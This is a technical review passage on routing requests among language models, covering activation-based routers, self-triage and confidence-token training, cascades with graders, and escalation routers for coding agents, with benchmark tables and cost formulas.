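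Varshney and colleagues tested the router on three rosters. The first two used results that Li and colleagues had collected for LLMRouterBench, and the third was the mixed roster of nine models.

| Roster | Best single model | Oracle router | Gain from activations | Gain from best text-based router | Share of routing gap closed by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 leading models, mostly from 2025 | 65.4% | 89.3% | +10.9 points | +8.3 points | 45.6% |
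| 20 small models | 71.2% | 92.0% | +4.2 points | +2.8 points | 20.4% |
| 9 mixed models | 82.2% | 89.4% | +1.2 points | +1.1 points | 17.3% |

Both gains, like the routing gap, are relative to the best single model. The activations helped most on the first roster. On the mixed roster, which has the newest models, they hardly improved on the text-based router. Varshney and colleagues point out that this roster left less room for improvement, since all nine models got more than half of the requests right.

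The headline saving of 74.3% on the first roster is relative to the most expensive model. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, a version that chose models by predicted accuracy alone cut the cost of 1,469 requests by about half, from $81.79 to $40.14, and raised accuracy from 65.4% to 76.0%. The $40.14 includes the encoder, which added less than 1% to the cost and about half a second to the wait. Answers took more than a minute on average in this test, so few users would notice the delay, but it would matter more for a one-line reply.

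The activations of Qwen3.5-122B, a larger open model, predicted GPT-OSS 20B's success better than GPT-OSS 20B's own activations did, with an AUC of 0.886 compared with 0.826. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a request the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the request is, whichever model answers it, though probes of what models represent about their own abilities are also relevant to this question.

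Torti and colleagues at MIT and Texas A&M tested activation-based routing on unfamiliar requests. They removed one source at a time from the training data, such as all the GSM8K questions, and then routed requests from that source. They scored each router by accuracy minus λ times cost, averaged over 13 values of λ.

| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
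| Nearest neighbours, text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours, activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| SharedTrunkNet, activations | 0.6949 | 0.7829 |

Nearest neighbours did no better than always using one model when it relied on ordinary embeddings, but did better on both datasets with activations from Qwen2.5-7B. SharedTrunkNet, a more elaborate predictor that selects and processes activations from the same encoder in its own way, beat nearest neighbours on only one dataset. Part of the improvement from activations came from better estimates of cost. On RouterBench, replacing only the cost estimates with ones based on activations raised the nearest-neighbour score to 0.6965, while replacing only the accuracy estimates raised it to 0.6754. On SPROUT, the accuracy estimates mattered more.

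When λ was zero, so that only accuracy counted, no router in this test beat the best single model. On unfamiliar work, the routers were useful for saving money. The routers also chose among older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact scores are a poor guide to results with current models.

### What prediction depends on

The graded requests have to resemble the real traffic. When Torti and colleagues removed a source from RouterBench, an average of 78% of a request's 100 nearest neighbours by text came from a single other source. That source was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model to use. Many neighbours also had a different answer format from the request, such as multiple choice instead of free text. Restricting the search to neighbours with the same format recovered most of the benefit of using activations on RouterBench, but much less on SPROUT.

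Routers that use a model's activations can still do worse on questions unlike their training data. Varshney and colleagues trained their router on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and tested it on humanities and social sciences. It scored only 0.7 points lower than a router trained on the full mix. But when they left Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, out of the training data, the router's accuracy on those questions was 32.9%, compared with 44.3% when similar questions had been included. A company whose requests are unlike those in public benchmarks will have to grade answers to some of its own requests to get suitable training data.

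The router also needs updating whenever the roster of models changes. *LLMRank* (2025) notes that adding a model often means retraining the whole router. A nearest-neighbour router needs no retraining, but someone still has to run the new model on the stored requests and grade its answers. For a dataset the size of SPROUT, that means another 45,000 answers. Moslem and Kelleher describe an approach that takes less work, ICL-Router, which profiles a new model from its results on a small, representative set of requests and leaves the router unchanged.

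Prediction also requires that a request's difficulty can be inferred from the request itself. Torti and colleagues checked whether a request's neighbours within the same subject were similar to it in difficulty. On RouterBench, they were only slightly more similar than requests picked at random, though the difference was larger on SPROUT. If a predictor can't tell easy requests from hard ones, its estimates stay near each model's average, and the rule keeps choosing the same model. *LLMRank* reports that many routers behave this way, sending most requests to whichever model is best overall at a given cost.

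Feng and colleagues' tests suggest that considering the request helps a router a great deal on general text tasks but not at all on images and time series. One of their routers, EloRouter, ignores the request and chooses by the models' overall ratings. With cost left out, it averaged 44.7 across all the tasks, close to the best router's 45.5. It scored far below the leader on general text tasks, 64.2 to 80.6, but came first on images and time series.

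Some requests contain almost no information about how hard they are to answer. A user might ask "Why does my program crash?" because of a misspelt name or because of a fault that appears once in a thousand runs.

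## The case for letting the model decide whether to pass a request on

Self-triage lets the model that would answer a request decide whether to pass it on. For example, a small model on a phone can either answer each request itself or send it to a much larger model in a data centre.

The main argument for this design is that a model may have information about its own limits that an outside router lacks. Two models can do equally well on history questions overall but have learned different facts in training. If a question asks who won a minor election in 1911, an outside router cannot determine from the wording which model learned the winner's name.

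Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such private information in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from its own activations as it read the question, then tried the same with other models' activations. Over all questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so the activations of one could be used to predict the success of the other. On the factual questions where the models differed, a model's own activations consistently predicted its success better, by about 5%. In mathematics, they had no advantage even on the questions where the models differed.

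Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained large models to predict success on MMLU questions before seeing an answer. Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 78.2% after similar training. They conclude that records of a model's past successes are more useful than its self-assessment. Their test didn't single out the questions on which the models differ, so self-prediction could still have a small advantage on particular facts.

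Self-triage also has practical advantages that don't depend on private information. The operator doesn't have to build or host a second system, which matters on a phone with little spare memory. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025) add in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* that external routers often have trouble judging difficulty from the prompt, especially when a task needs complex reasoning.

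Self-triage might also keep up with changes in a model's ability, because the model's judgement could change along with its skills. A per-request predictor needs fresh grades after a company retrains the model.

### How a model can pass on a request

In the simplest form, the model chooses whether to answer or delegate before it attempts the request. The operator's instructions describe the two options, and the model replies with its choice, sometimes after a short explanation.

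The model can instead state a probability, such as a 70% chance of being right. The operator sets a threshold and can move it later without retraining. But in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) found that stated probabilities can cluster around a few values. If half of all requests get the same number, no threshold can separate them. An operator with access to the model's internal probabilities can avoid this by asking a yes-or-no question and reading how much probability the model gives to "yes".

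In Chuang and colleagues' own method, the small model learns to produce a special marker, called a confidence token, after its answer. It therefore has to write an answer even if the system then discards it, as in a cascade. The overview *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model on a device tries the task and inspects its own reasoning before deciding whether to escalate. According to the overview, this is substantially more accurate than using an external classifier, because the model has already worked on the problem when it decides.

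On long tasks, a model can also ask for help without handing the task over. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, the cheaper Claude Sonnet carries out a task and consults the stronger Claude Opus when it needs guidance. Opus sends advice to Sonnet and never writes to the user. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* lists suitable times to ask for advice, including when the model is committing to an approach, stuck on a recurring error or declaring a task complete.

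Anthropic reports that the pair scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software tasks in several programming languages, at 11.9% lower cost per task. This comparison doesn't show whether Sonnet asks for advice at the right times, since advice at fixed intervals might have helped as much. *Advisor tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, describes the arrangement as a weaker fit for single questions, where there is nothing to plan.

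### When passing on is worth the cost

Let p be the small model's chance of answering a request correctly and q the stronger model's chance. A wrong answer costs the operator E, and handing the request over costs H. If the small model keeps the request, the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If it passes the request on, the operator pays H and still faces an expected error cost of (1 − q)E. Passing on is therefore cheaper when

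H + (1 − q)E < (1 − p)E

which simplifies to

(q − p)E > H

or, as a threshold on the small model's chance,

p < q − H/E

Per-request prediction rests on the same trade-off, but here p comes from the model itself.

Suppose an error costs $4 and handing a request over costs $1. If the stronger model is always right, the small model should hand over any request it has less than a 75% chance of getting right. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 65%, because the stronger model will also get some requests wrong.

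*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the formula with q = 1, for a model that can refer a yes-or-no decision to a person. The person can't be wrong in that setting because the correct decision is whatever they prefer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) keeps q in the formula and adds the cost of the small model's remaining work, which the operator saves by passing the task on early. If that work costs 20 cents, the threshold in the example rises from 0.65 to 0.70.

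An inflated self-report can reverse the decision. Suppose q is 0.9 and the small model's chance of success is 0.6, but its self-report is 0.85. Because 0.85 is above the 0.65 threshold, the small model keeps the request, at an expected cost of $1.60. Passing it on would have had an expected cost of $1.40, or $1.00 if the stronger model were always right.

If the threshold is 0.65, a model that always overstates its chance of success by 0.25 will hand over a request only when its real chance is below 0.40. An operator who has measured this bias can correct for it by raising the threshold to 0.90, but this fails if the bias varies from one request to the next. Errors that don't move the reported chance across the threshold don't change the decision. For example, a model with a 0.8 chance that reports 0.95 still correctly keeps the request.

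Even a perfect self-report supplies only p, and the rule also needs q. In these invented cases, an error again costs $4 and handing over costs $1:

| Request | Small model's chance p | Stronger model's chance q | Expected saving on errors | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 0.95 | 0.98 | $0.12 | Keep |
| Obscure fact | 0.05 | 0.95 | $3.60 | Pass on |
| Unsolved problem | 0.05 | 0.10 | $0.20 | Keep |

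The small model would report the same 5% for the obscure fact and the unsolved problem, but only the obscure fact is worth handing over. An operator could use the stronger model's average accuracy for q, but that would treat both requests alike and spend a dollar on the unsolved problem to save 20 cents.

### Training a confidence token

Chuang and colleagues' method, Self-REF, teaches a small model to label its own answers as confident or unconfident. The model first answers a set of training questions. The researchers append a "confident" token to each correct answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one, then fine-tune the model (continue its training) on these examples. They train it to produce the "unconfident" tokens but not the wrong answers before them, so that it learns to flag its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

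After training, the model writes an answer and the software reads the probabilities of the two tokens. The confidence score is

P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If the score is below a threshold, the request goes to the stronger model.

Chuang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B as the small model and Llama 3 70B as the strong one. For each kind of confidence score, they measured how many requests the small model had to pass on before the pair matched the 70B model's accuracy. The test sets included OpenbookQA, which requires common knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and MedQA, which comes from medical board exams.

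| Share of requests passed on | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Probability of the answer after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence token | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

With Mistral 7B as the small model, the confidence-token method needed to pass on between 50% and 75% of requests. Some of the saving comes from fine-tuning, which Chuang and colleagues acknowledge improved the small models' knowledge of the tasks. The 70B model received no such training.

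Routing depends mostly on whether the scores rank likely failures below likely successes. If they do, an operator can find a suitable threshold by trial, even if answers scored 0.8 aren't right 80% of the time. Good calibration did not guarantee good routing on MMLU, where Llama's confidence token did worst of the five methods on cross-entropy, one measure of calibration, but needed the fewest calls to the 70B model.

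The token can still be wrong. In one example, the 8B model gave a wrong answer to a question about processor cycles and marked it as confident. In another, it answered a question about the English Reformation correctly but marked the answer as unconfident, so the system generated an unnecessary second answer.

Chuang and colleagues also trained the models on OpenbookQA and tested them on MMLU. They call the resulting loss slight. That is fair for Mistral, which had to pass on 75% of requests instead of 70%, but Llama's share rose from about 40% to 70%.

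### Training a choice before any attempt

A small model produces a confidence token only after it has written an answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger model.

Instructions alone didn't get models to choose usefully between answering a request and passing it on. Every model tested without training for this choice, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to answer more of the 490 mathematics problems than it solved, and some chose to answer nearly all of them. This is consistent with other evidence that models are overconfident.

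For the training experiments, Yang and colleagues used six open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The mathematics problems ranged from school exercises in GSM8K to the AIME, a difficult American competition. The science questions were multiple choice and covered biology, chemistry, health and physics.

Yang and colleagues had each model attempt every training question five times. In mathematics, they labelled a question "solve" if at least one attempt was correct. In science, where a model can guess the right option, they required at least three correct attempts and shuffled the options each time. They labelled all other questions "delegate".

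They then compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce example outputs. The examples contained either the label alone, the model's own explanation followed by the label, or a much larger model's explanation followed by the label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 otherwise.

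The reinforcement learning compares 16 outputs for the same question, and the model learns nothing from the comparison when they all earn the same reward. This happened often, because an untrained Qwen model frequently chose to solve the question itself in all 16. Yang and colleagues therefore began with questions that had produced both decisions. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 183 of 2,260 mathematics questions had done so. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model went on to attempt 484 of the 490 test problems itself instead of passing them on.

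Self-assessment training can change the ability that the model is supposed to assess. Yang and colleagues therefore had each trained model attempt the test questions again, and graded its decisions against its new ability. Their main measure, macro-F1, scores the "solve" and "delegate" decisions separately and averages the two. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always chose to solve would have scored 0.43 in this test. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics:

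| Training | Macro-F1 | Share of original solving accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Supervised, own explanation | 0.65 | 95.0% |
| Supervised, larger model's explanation | 0.64 | 96.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% |

Label-only training badly damaged most of the models' ability to solve problems. The six models kept an average of 33.7% of their original accuracy in mathematics and 19.9% in science, compared with 100.8% and 102.0% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also produced the best decisions in most cases. An exception was the 14-billion-parameter model in science, which scored 0.57 with reinforcement learning and 0.61 with supervised training that used its own explanations.

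A model could stop solving some problems and start solving others without its average accuracy changing. To check for this, Yang and colleagues compared the five-attempt labels before and after reinforcement learning. On average, 4.5% of the labels changed, slightly less than the 5.4% they expected from chance differences between two sets of attempts.

The study offers weaker evidence that self-triage will follow changes in ability. When label-only training damaged the 4-billion-parameter model's science skills, its decisions kept moving closer to the original labels and further from what it could now do. Reinforcement learning kept the decisions in line with current ability, but that ability had hardly changed. Neither result shows what would happen if a model became much better.

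Yang and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the unmodified model's internal representation of each question. This leaves the solver's skills intact, so it is an obvious alternative to retraining the whole model. In mathematics, the classifier scored 0.70 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.71 for the 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same set of runs. Scores were lower in science, but reinforcement learning did better there too.

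### From better choices to better answers

Yang and colleagues tested the choices as a routing method by pairing the small models with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, on the 490 mathematics problems.

| Accuracy | Small model with 1.7 billion parameters | Small model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Random router, same number of calls as self-triage | 0.65 | 0.72 |
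| Self-triage | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Large model only | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The 4-billion-parameter model passed 73 problems (15%) on to the large model, and the pair gained roughly two-thirds of the accuracy that using the large model alone would have added. Each decision took 0.39 seconds and 151 tokens on average. The model can save most of those tokens by giving its decision before the explanation, although this lowered macro-F1 by up to 4.7 points on a 100-point scale.

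A model could do well in this test just by recognising where problems came from, keeping the school exercises and passing on the AIME problems, without judging any problem individually. Yang and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the decisions within each source, which kept the number of problems passed on from each source the same but made the choice of problems random.

On the 100-point scale, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.1 with its real decisions and an average of 70.5 with shuffled ones. All six models scored higher with their real decisions, by 3.4 to 9.6 points, so they were distinguishing easier problems from harder ones within a source. But the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 51 before training, so most of its improvement could have come from learning how many problems to pass on from each source, which a short table could also provide.

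The training carried over to programming, although none of the models had been trained to assess themselves on it. Before training, the two smaller Qwen models passed on at most two of 722 Python problems. Training on mathematics raised the smallest model's macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.64, and training on science raised the 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.41 to 0.63. The trained models kept 95% to 99% of the easy problems in one subset and 11% to 33% of the hard ones, depending on the model and its training.

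The models still kept too many problems of medium difficulty. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics kept 80% of these problems but could solve only 32% of them in a single attempt. Its mathematics training also transferred weakly to science, where it scored 0.51, compared with 0.64 after training on science itself.

### Whose ability the choice reflects

A model might learn which problems are hard for language models in general but nothing about its own abilities. If so, an outside router could make the same choices. To test this on the programming problems, Yang and colleagues had the Qwen models and OLMoE, a model from another developer, attempt each problem 32 times. They then compared the Qwen models' decisions with their own success rates and with OLMoE's.

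The decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success after controlling for OLMoE's success, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success after controlling for the model's own. Self-triage also beat a rule that delegated the same number of problems but chose the ones on which OLMoE had done worst. The difference was 0.05 to 0.06 in macro-F1, although self-triage used only the text of each problem.

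These results are good evidence that the decisions contain something specific to the model, but weaker evidence that an outside router couldn't match them, because OLMoE is a single model with its own gaps. A predictor trained on the Qwen models' past results, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, would be harder to beat. Differences between model sizes were also uneven. The decisions trained for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models kept almost exactly the same share of problems, about 89%.

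### Learning what the stronger model can do

Yang and colleagues measured the problem of the missing q by pairing the smallest Qwen model with Qwen3-32B on the science questions. The small model failed on 49.1% of the questions, and the larger model could correctly answer only some of those, amounting to 29.9% of all the questions. Even if the small model passed on only the questions it would get wrong, about two in five of those requests would therefore be wasted.

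To fix this, they changed the reward. When the small model chose to solve a question, its reward was its own average success rate on that question, and when it chose to delegate, its reward was the larger model's success rate minus a fixed penalty. The small model could then learn which kinds of questions the larger one tends to get right. The resulting pairs were more accurate than the other practical methods at the same rate of delegation. Because the small model has learned about one particular partner, it would probably need more training to work with a new one.

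The exact form of the reward matters. *xRouter* (2025) trains a model that can answer directly or call other models, with a reward of

success × (K − λC)

where success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost of the calls and λ sets the weight of cost. Failure earns nothing, however much it cost. Suppose K is 10, λC is 2 for one call to a stronger model, and the small model's own cost is negligible. On the unsolved problem from the earlier table, answering directly has an expected reward of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and calling the stronger model has one of 0.10 × 8 = 0.8. This reward therefore favours the call. If the cost of the call counted whether or not it succeeded, the expected reward would be 0.10 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the small model would do better to keep the problem.

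Training can also produce a model that always makes the same choice. Fang and colleagues filter the training prompts to prevent their on-device model from answering everything itself or sending everything to the cloud. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, high delegation costs led the small model to stop delegating.

### Where the evidence stops

The trained models in these experiments were mostly small, and all were open. An operator who rents a closed model may be unable to retrain it and have to rely on instructions, which worked poorly in Yang and colleagues' tests. Nearly all the tasks also had answers that software could check. Nobody can count the correct attempts at a condolence letter, so it is unclear what labels a model should learn from for that kind of task.

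Even for checkable tasks, the label may not match the operator's needs. A model with a 20% chance of solving a mathematics problem has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so Yang and colleagues' main labels would usually mark the problem as one to keep. But a user who receives one answer would get a wrong one four times out of five, and with the thresholds of 0.65 or 0.75 in the earlier example, the model should pass the problem on. The version that rewards both models' success avoids this mismatch because it uses the chance of success on a single attempt.

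A model that decides before attempting a request also lacks information that an attempt would provide. In science, the 4-billion-parameter model's trained choice scored only 0.64, while Yang and colleagues got 0.75 by sampling five answers from the untrained model and checking how far they agreed, though generating five answers took far more computation. In mathematics, the trained choice did slightly better than the sampling method, scoring 0.80 against 0.78.

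## The case for escalating only after an attempt

Task labels, predictions and most forms of self-triage involve judging a request before any model has tried to answer it. A cascade lets a cheap model try first. In *State of LLM Routers in 2026*, the blogger pakodas argues that the difficulty of an instruction such as "fix this bug" often becomes clear only once work has begun.

### One answer, then perhaps another

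The cheap model answers first, and a check scores its answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the user receives that answer. If not, the stronger model answers the same request, and the user receives its answer instead. With three or more models, the process can repeat.

In the running example of 100 requests, the cheap model gets 80 right, and the strong model could correct 15 of the 20 errors. Suppose the check escalates 12 of those 15, along with 3 requests that neither model can answer and 5 that both get right. The pair then scores 92%. Per 1,000 requests, the cheap model costs $1, and the strong model, which handles a fifth of them, adds $2.

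| Invented example | Cost per 1,000 requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random router | $3.00 | 82.2% |
| Cascade | $3.00 | 92% |
| Strong model only | $10.00 | 90% |
| Oracle router | $2.35 | 95% |

The cascade beats the strong model because it keeps the 5 answers that only the cheap model gets right. It still wastes 80 cents of the $3, since 8 of its 20 escalations change nothing.

This approach is weakest when wrong answers look like good ones. Suppose the check gives 6 of the 12 errors it used to catch the same high scores as correct answers. It now escalates only 14 requests, which lowers the cost to $2.40, but accuracy falls to 86%, below that of the strong model alone.

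A stricter threshold hardly helps. The 86 answers that pass the check include 9 errors that the strong model could correct and 5 correct answers that it would get wrong. If all 86 have similar scores, a stricter threshold effectively picks among them at random. Escalating ten more answers then adds $1 per 1,000 requests and, on average, less than half a correct answer. Escalating everything would give 90% accuracy for $11, a dollar more than using the strong model from the start.

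A cascade also needs a large difference in price. If the cheap model costs c, the strong one costs C and the check is free, escalating a share e of requests saves money only when

c + eC < C, or e < 1 − c/C

With the cheap model at $1 and the strong model at $10, the cascade is cheaper than using the strong model alone as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of requests. If the cheap model cost $5, the limit would be 50%. Escalated requests also take longer, because the user waits for two answers and a check.

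### Ways to check an answer

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early LLM cascade with a separate grader. In one task, the models read financial headlines and identified which way the gold price was moving, if the headline indicated it. GPT-J, a small open model, answered first. DistilBERT, a still smaller language model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether an answer was right, then scored the answer. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L, a model from AI21, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the remaining headlines.

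Chen and colleagues' software chose the models, their order and the thresholds together to get the most accuracy from a fixed budget. At a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 on the headlines, partly because a cheap model was right and GPT-4 wrong on up to 6% of them.

Chen and colleagues are best known for cutting costs by up to 98%, a figure from the headlines task when the cascade only had to match GPT-4. The reduction was 73% on a task about legal sentences and 59% on questions about a passage of text. Like a per-request predictor, the grader needs labelled examples that resemble the requests it will handle.

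*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) has the small model check its own answers instead of using a trained grader. The model answers a question about a supplied text, then receives the text, the question and its answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. The software repeats this check several times with some randomness, and the share of "correct" verdicts becomes the score. In one example, Llama 2 13B answered that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, then rejected that answer after checking it against the text, which gave the date as about 2737 BC.

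Because these verdicts are noisy, one version of AutoMix interprets them using a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for making choices when the true situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is how well each model would do on the question. From as few as 50 examples, the router learns which scores tend to go with which outcomes. It then keeps or escalates the answer based on expected performance minus λ times cost. If very low scores mostly came with questions that the larger model also failed, the router can keep the small model's answer and avoid the expense of calling the larger one.

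Aggarwal and colleagues report that AutoMix cut costs by more than half for comparable performance on five datasets. Every task came with a text or a dialogue to check the answer against. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier findings that models are poor at verifying their own reasoning without such a text.

Other checks cost less or give firmer evidence. A model computes a probability for each token as it writes, so an operator with access to those probabilities can score an answer at almost no extra cost. Checking whether several answers agree requires no such access, but the operator pays for every answer. In the running example, generating five answers from the cheap model per request would raise the cascade's cost from $3 to $7. Software tests can be the most reliable check, but they only work for some tasks.

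| Check | What it requires | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's internal numbers | Wrong answers that the model rates as very likely |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to each request | A mistake that recurs in every sample |
| Separate grader | Labelled examples or another capable model | Errors unlike those in its training |
| Tests and tool errors | Work that software can run | Faults that no test covers |

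A grader isn't really separate if it runs on the model that produced the answer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of programming agents, describes one agent built this way and points out that its critic shares the generator's biases.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

A simple cascade uses only the first model's confidence to decide whether to pass on a request. But the rule in the previous section also depends on the stronger model's chance of success. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when it is safe to ignore that chance.

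If the second model is equally reliable on every request, the requests where the first model is least confident are also the ones with the largest expected gain from escalating. Ranking requests by confidence is then enough to choose which to escalate. It is also enough when the second model's reliability varies, as long as ranking by expected gain would give the same order.

Jitkrittum and colleagues then built cases with image classifiers where the orders differ. In one, the first model recognised all kinds of objects, while the second had trained on every available dog picture but few others. The simple cascade sent the second model any picture on which the first had low confidence, including pictures without dogs, on which the second was often worse. In another, they gave random labels to the training images in some categories. Neither model could then do better than chance on those categories,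 but the cascade still escalated them because the first model's confidence was low. In the third, some categories had few training examples, and the larger model handled those categories better than the smaller one.

A small extra network can reduce the problem. It uses all of the first model's probabilities to predict whether the second model would do better, without running the second model. This improved results in all three settings, but added little when the second model was good at everything. In one test with a partial specialist, the network fitted its training examples closely and did worse on new ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues left language models for later work, though LLM rosters also contain specialists and face some requests that no model on the roster can handle.

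### Combining prediction with a cascade

An ordinary cascade has to start with the cheap model even when the request is plainly too hard for it. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, removed this restriction. Their method, cascade routing, can start with any model, skip models and stop at any point. At each step it considers every set of models that includes those already called, and picks the set with the highest value of

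expected quality of the best answer − λ × total cost

In the paper's example, a cheap model costs 0.5 and has an estimated quality of 0.5, while a strong one costs 1 and has an estimated quality of 0.8. The score is estimated quality minus λ times total cost. With λ at 0.1, the cheap model scores 0.45 and the strong one 0.70, so the router calls the strong model first. If the answer is poor and the strong model's estimated quality drops to 0.1, stopping there scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Calling the cheap model as well scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, so the router calls it.

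Dekoninck and colleagues also show that a cascade is worth having only when the estimate made after an answer is much better than the estimate made in advance. Otherwise the operator should send each request straight to the most suitable model. Their tests include both cases. Each score below is the average quality over budgets ranging from the cheapest model to the most expensive, and the random mix is the same sort of baseline as the random router.

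| Task and models | Random mix | Routing in advance | Ordinary cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, 10 models | 40.51 | 40.47 | 38.52 | 54.12 |
| Mathematics and code, specialist models | 45.21 | 58.20 | 47.03 | 58.20 |
| Choosing an option, Llama models | 74.28 | 74.92 | 74.81 | 75.52 |
| Choosing an option, Gemma models | 61.68 | 64.44 | 54.32 | 64.84 |

The software repair tasks provide the strongest evidence for judging after an attempt, since routing in advance did no better than chance. But the cascade could run the same tests that determined the final score. Dekoninck and colleagues reasonably argue that writing a test for a bug is often easier than fixing it, but a real company's tests would be less complete. Even with this perfect check, the ordinary cascade did badly. Its threshold could only accept every first answer or keep calling models until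 one passed, with no way to weigh the cost of another attempt against the chance that it would help.

On mathematics and code, the router was given the benchmark each request came from, which amounts to a task label. This was enough to choose between a mathematics model and a programming model, and first attempts added nothing. The last two rows used token probabilities as the check. Cascade routing gained little there, and with the Gemma models the ordinary cascade scored seven points below the random mix. These results give little reason to prefer a cascade to a good prediction for work without a reliable test.

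### Agents that produce evidence as they work

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. These steps produce test results and error messages, which a router can use to decide during the task whether to switch models. NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Switchyard includes two routers that do this.

NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* documents the simpler one. The weak model handles the first two turns unsupervised. From the third turn, another LLM acts as a judge. It receives the original instructions, the first user message and a shortened selection of recent messages, and checks for repeated errors, loops, drift from the task or premature claims to have finished. By default, one verdict in favour of escalation moves the task to the strong model, which keeps it to the end. An operator can require more than one verdict.

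If the judge times out or returns an unreadable reply, the weak model continues. This keeps costs down during a fault, but a broken judge never escalates anything. According to the documentation, setting the token limit too low can cause this on every turn, without an alert. The judge may also miss a loop longer than the stretch of messages it sees.

Switchyard's stage router can move work from a cheaper model to a stronger one and back. According to NVIDIA, serious errors or long, unproductive exploration favour the stronger model, while steady edits with passing tests favour the cheaper one. If these signals are unclear, the router can call an LLM judge.

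The savings reported for Switchyard are claims by NVIDIA and its partners. NVIDIA says LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, tested the escalation router on 145 tasks with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Claude Opus 4.8. The router sent 7% of calls to Opus and cost 74% less than a frontier model alone, while accuracy fell by about 6 points. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used the stage-routing method with Opus 5 and Kimi K2.7. This setup scored 50.6% on Cognition's own benchmark, 2.8 points below Opus 5, at about 28% lower cost.

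NVIDIA gives no score for the cheap model alone or for a random router in either test, so the figures don't show that the routers escalate at the right moments. NVIDIA also claims to match Opus 4.8's accuracy at roughly a third of the cost, but Shivam notes in *AI agents are changing how companies choose* that this figure comes from an internal benchmark, not an independent audit. Classmethod's *I tried NVIDIA's new LLM routing infrastructure NeMo Switchyard* lists the software as version 0.1.0, in alpha.

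### Damage before the failure shows

A wrong answer does no harm if the check stops it before the user sees it, but an agent's mistakes can take effect at once. If a cheap model deletes a customer's records on its second turn, Switchyard's judge hasn't started yet, and a stronger model can't undo the deletion. A programmer can limit this risk by letting the agent edit only a copy of the code. A sent email can't be taken back, so for actions like that the operator needs to choose the model before the agent acts.

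A bad start can also mislead the stronger model. In *SWE-Router* (2026), a weak model works on a software problem for a fixed number of turns, and a trained predictor then estimates its chance of success from the record. If the chance is too low, the strong model starts over from the original request, because seeing the weak model's reasoning can bias it towards the same mistakes. The operator still pays for the abandoned turns, and the strong model may have to find the relevant files again.

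### The cost of moving a long task

If the stronger model continues the work instead, it has to read everything so far. LLMs process the whole conversation at each step, but a provider can cache the results of earlier processing and charge less for reusing them. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) cites Claude Sonnet prices at which cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate. A model that joins partway through has no cache for the conversation.

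*SCX Router* (2026) writes the cost of the next step as

r × history + input price × new input + output price × expected output

For a model that is new to the conversation, r is the full input price. For the current model, it is

q × cached price + (1 − q) × full input price

where q is the probability that its cache is still usable.

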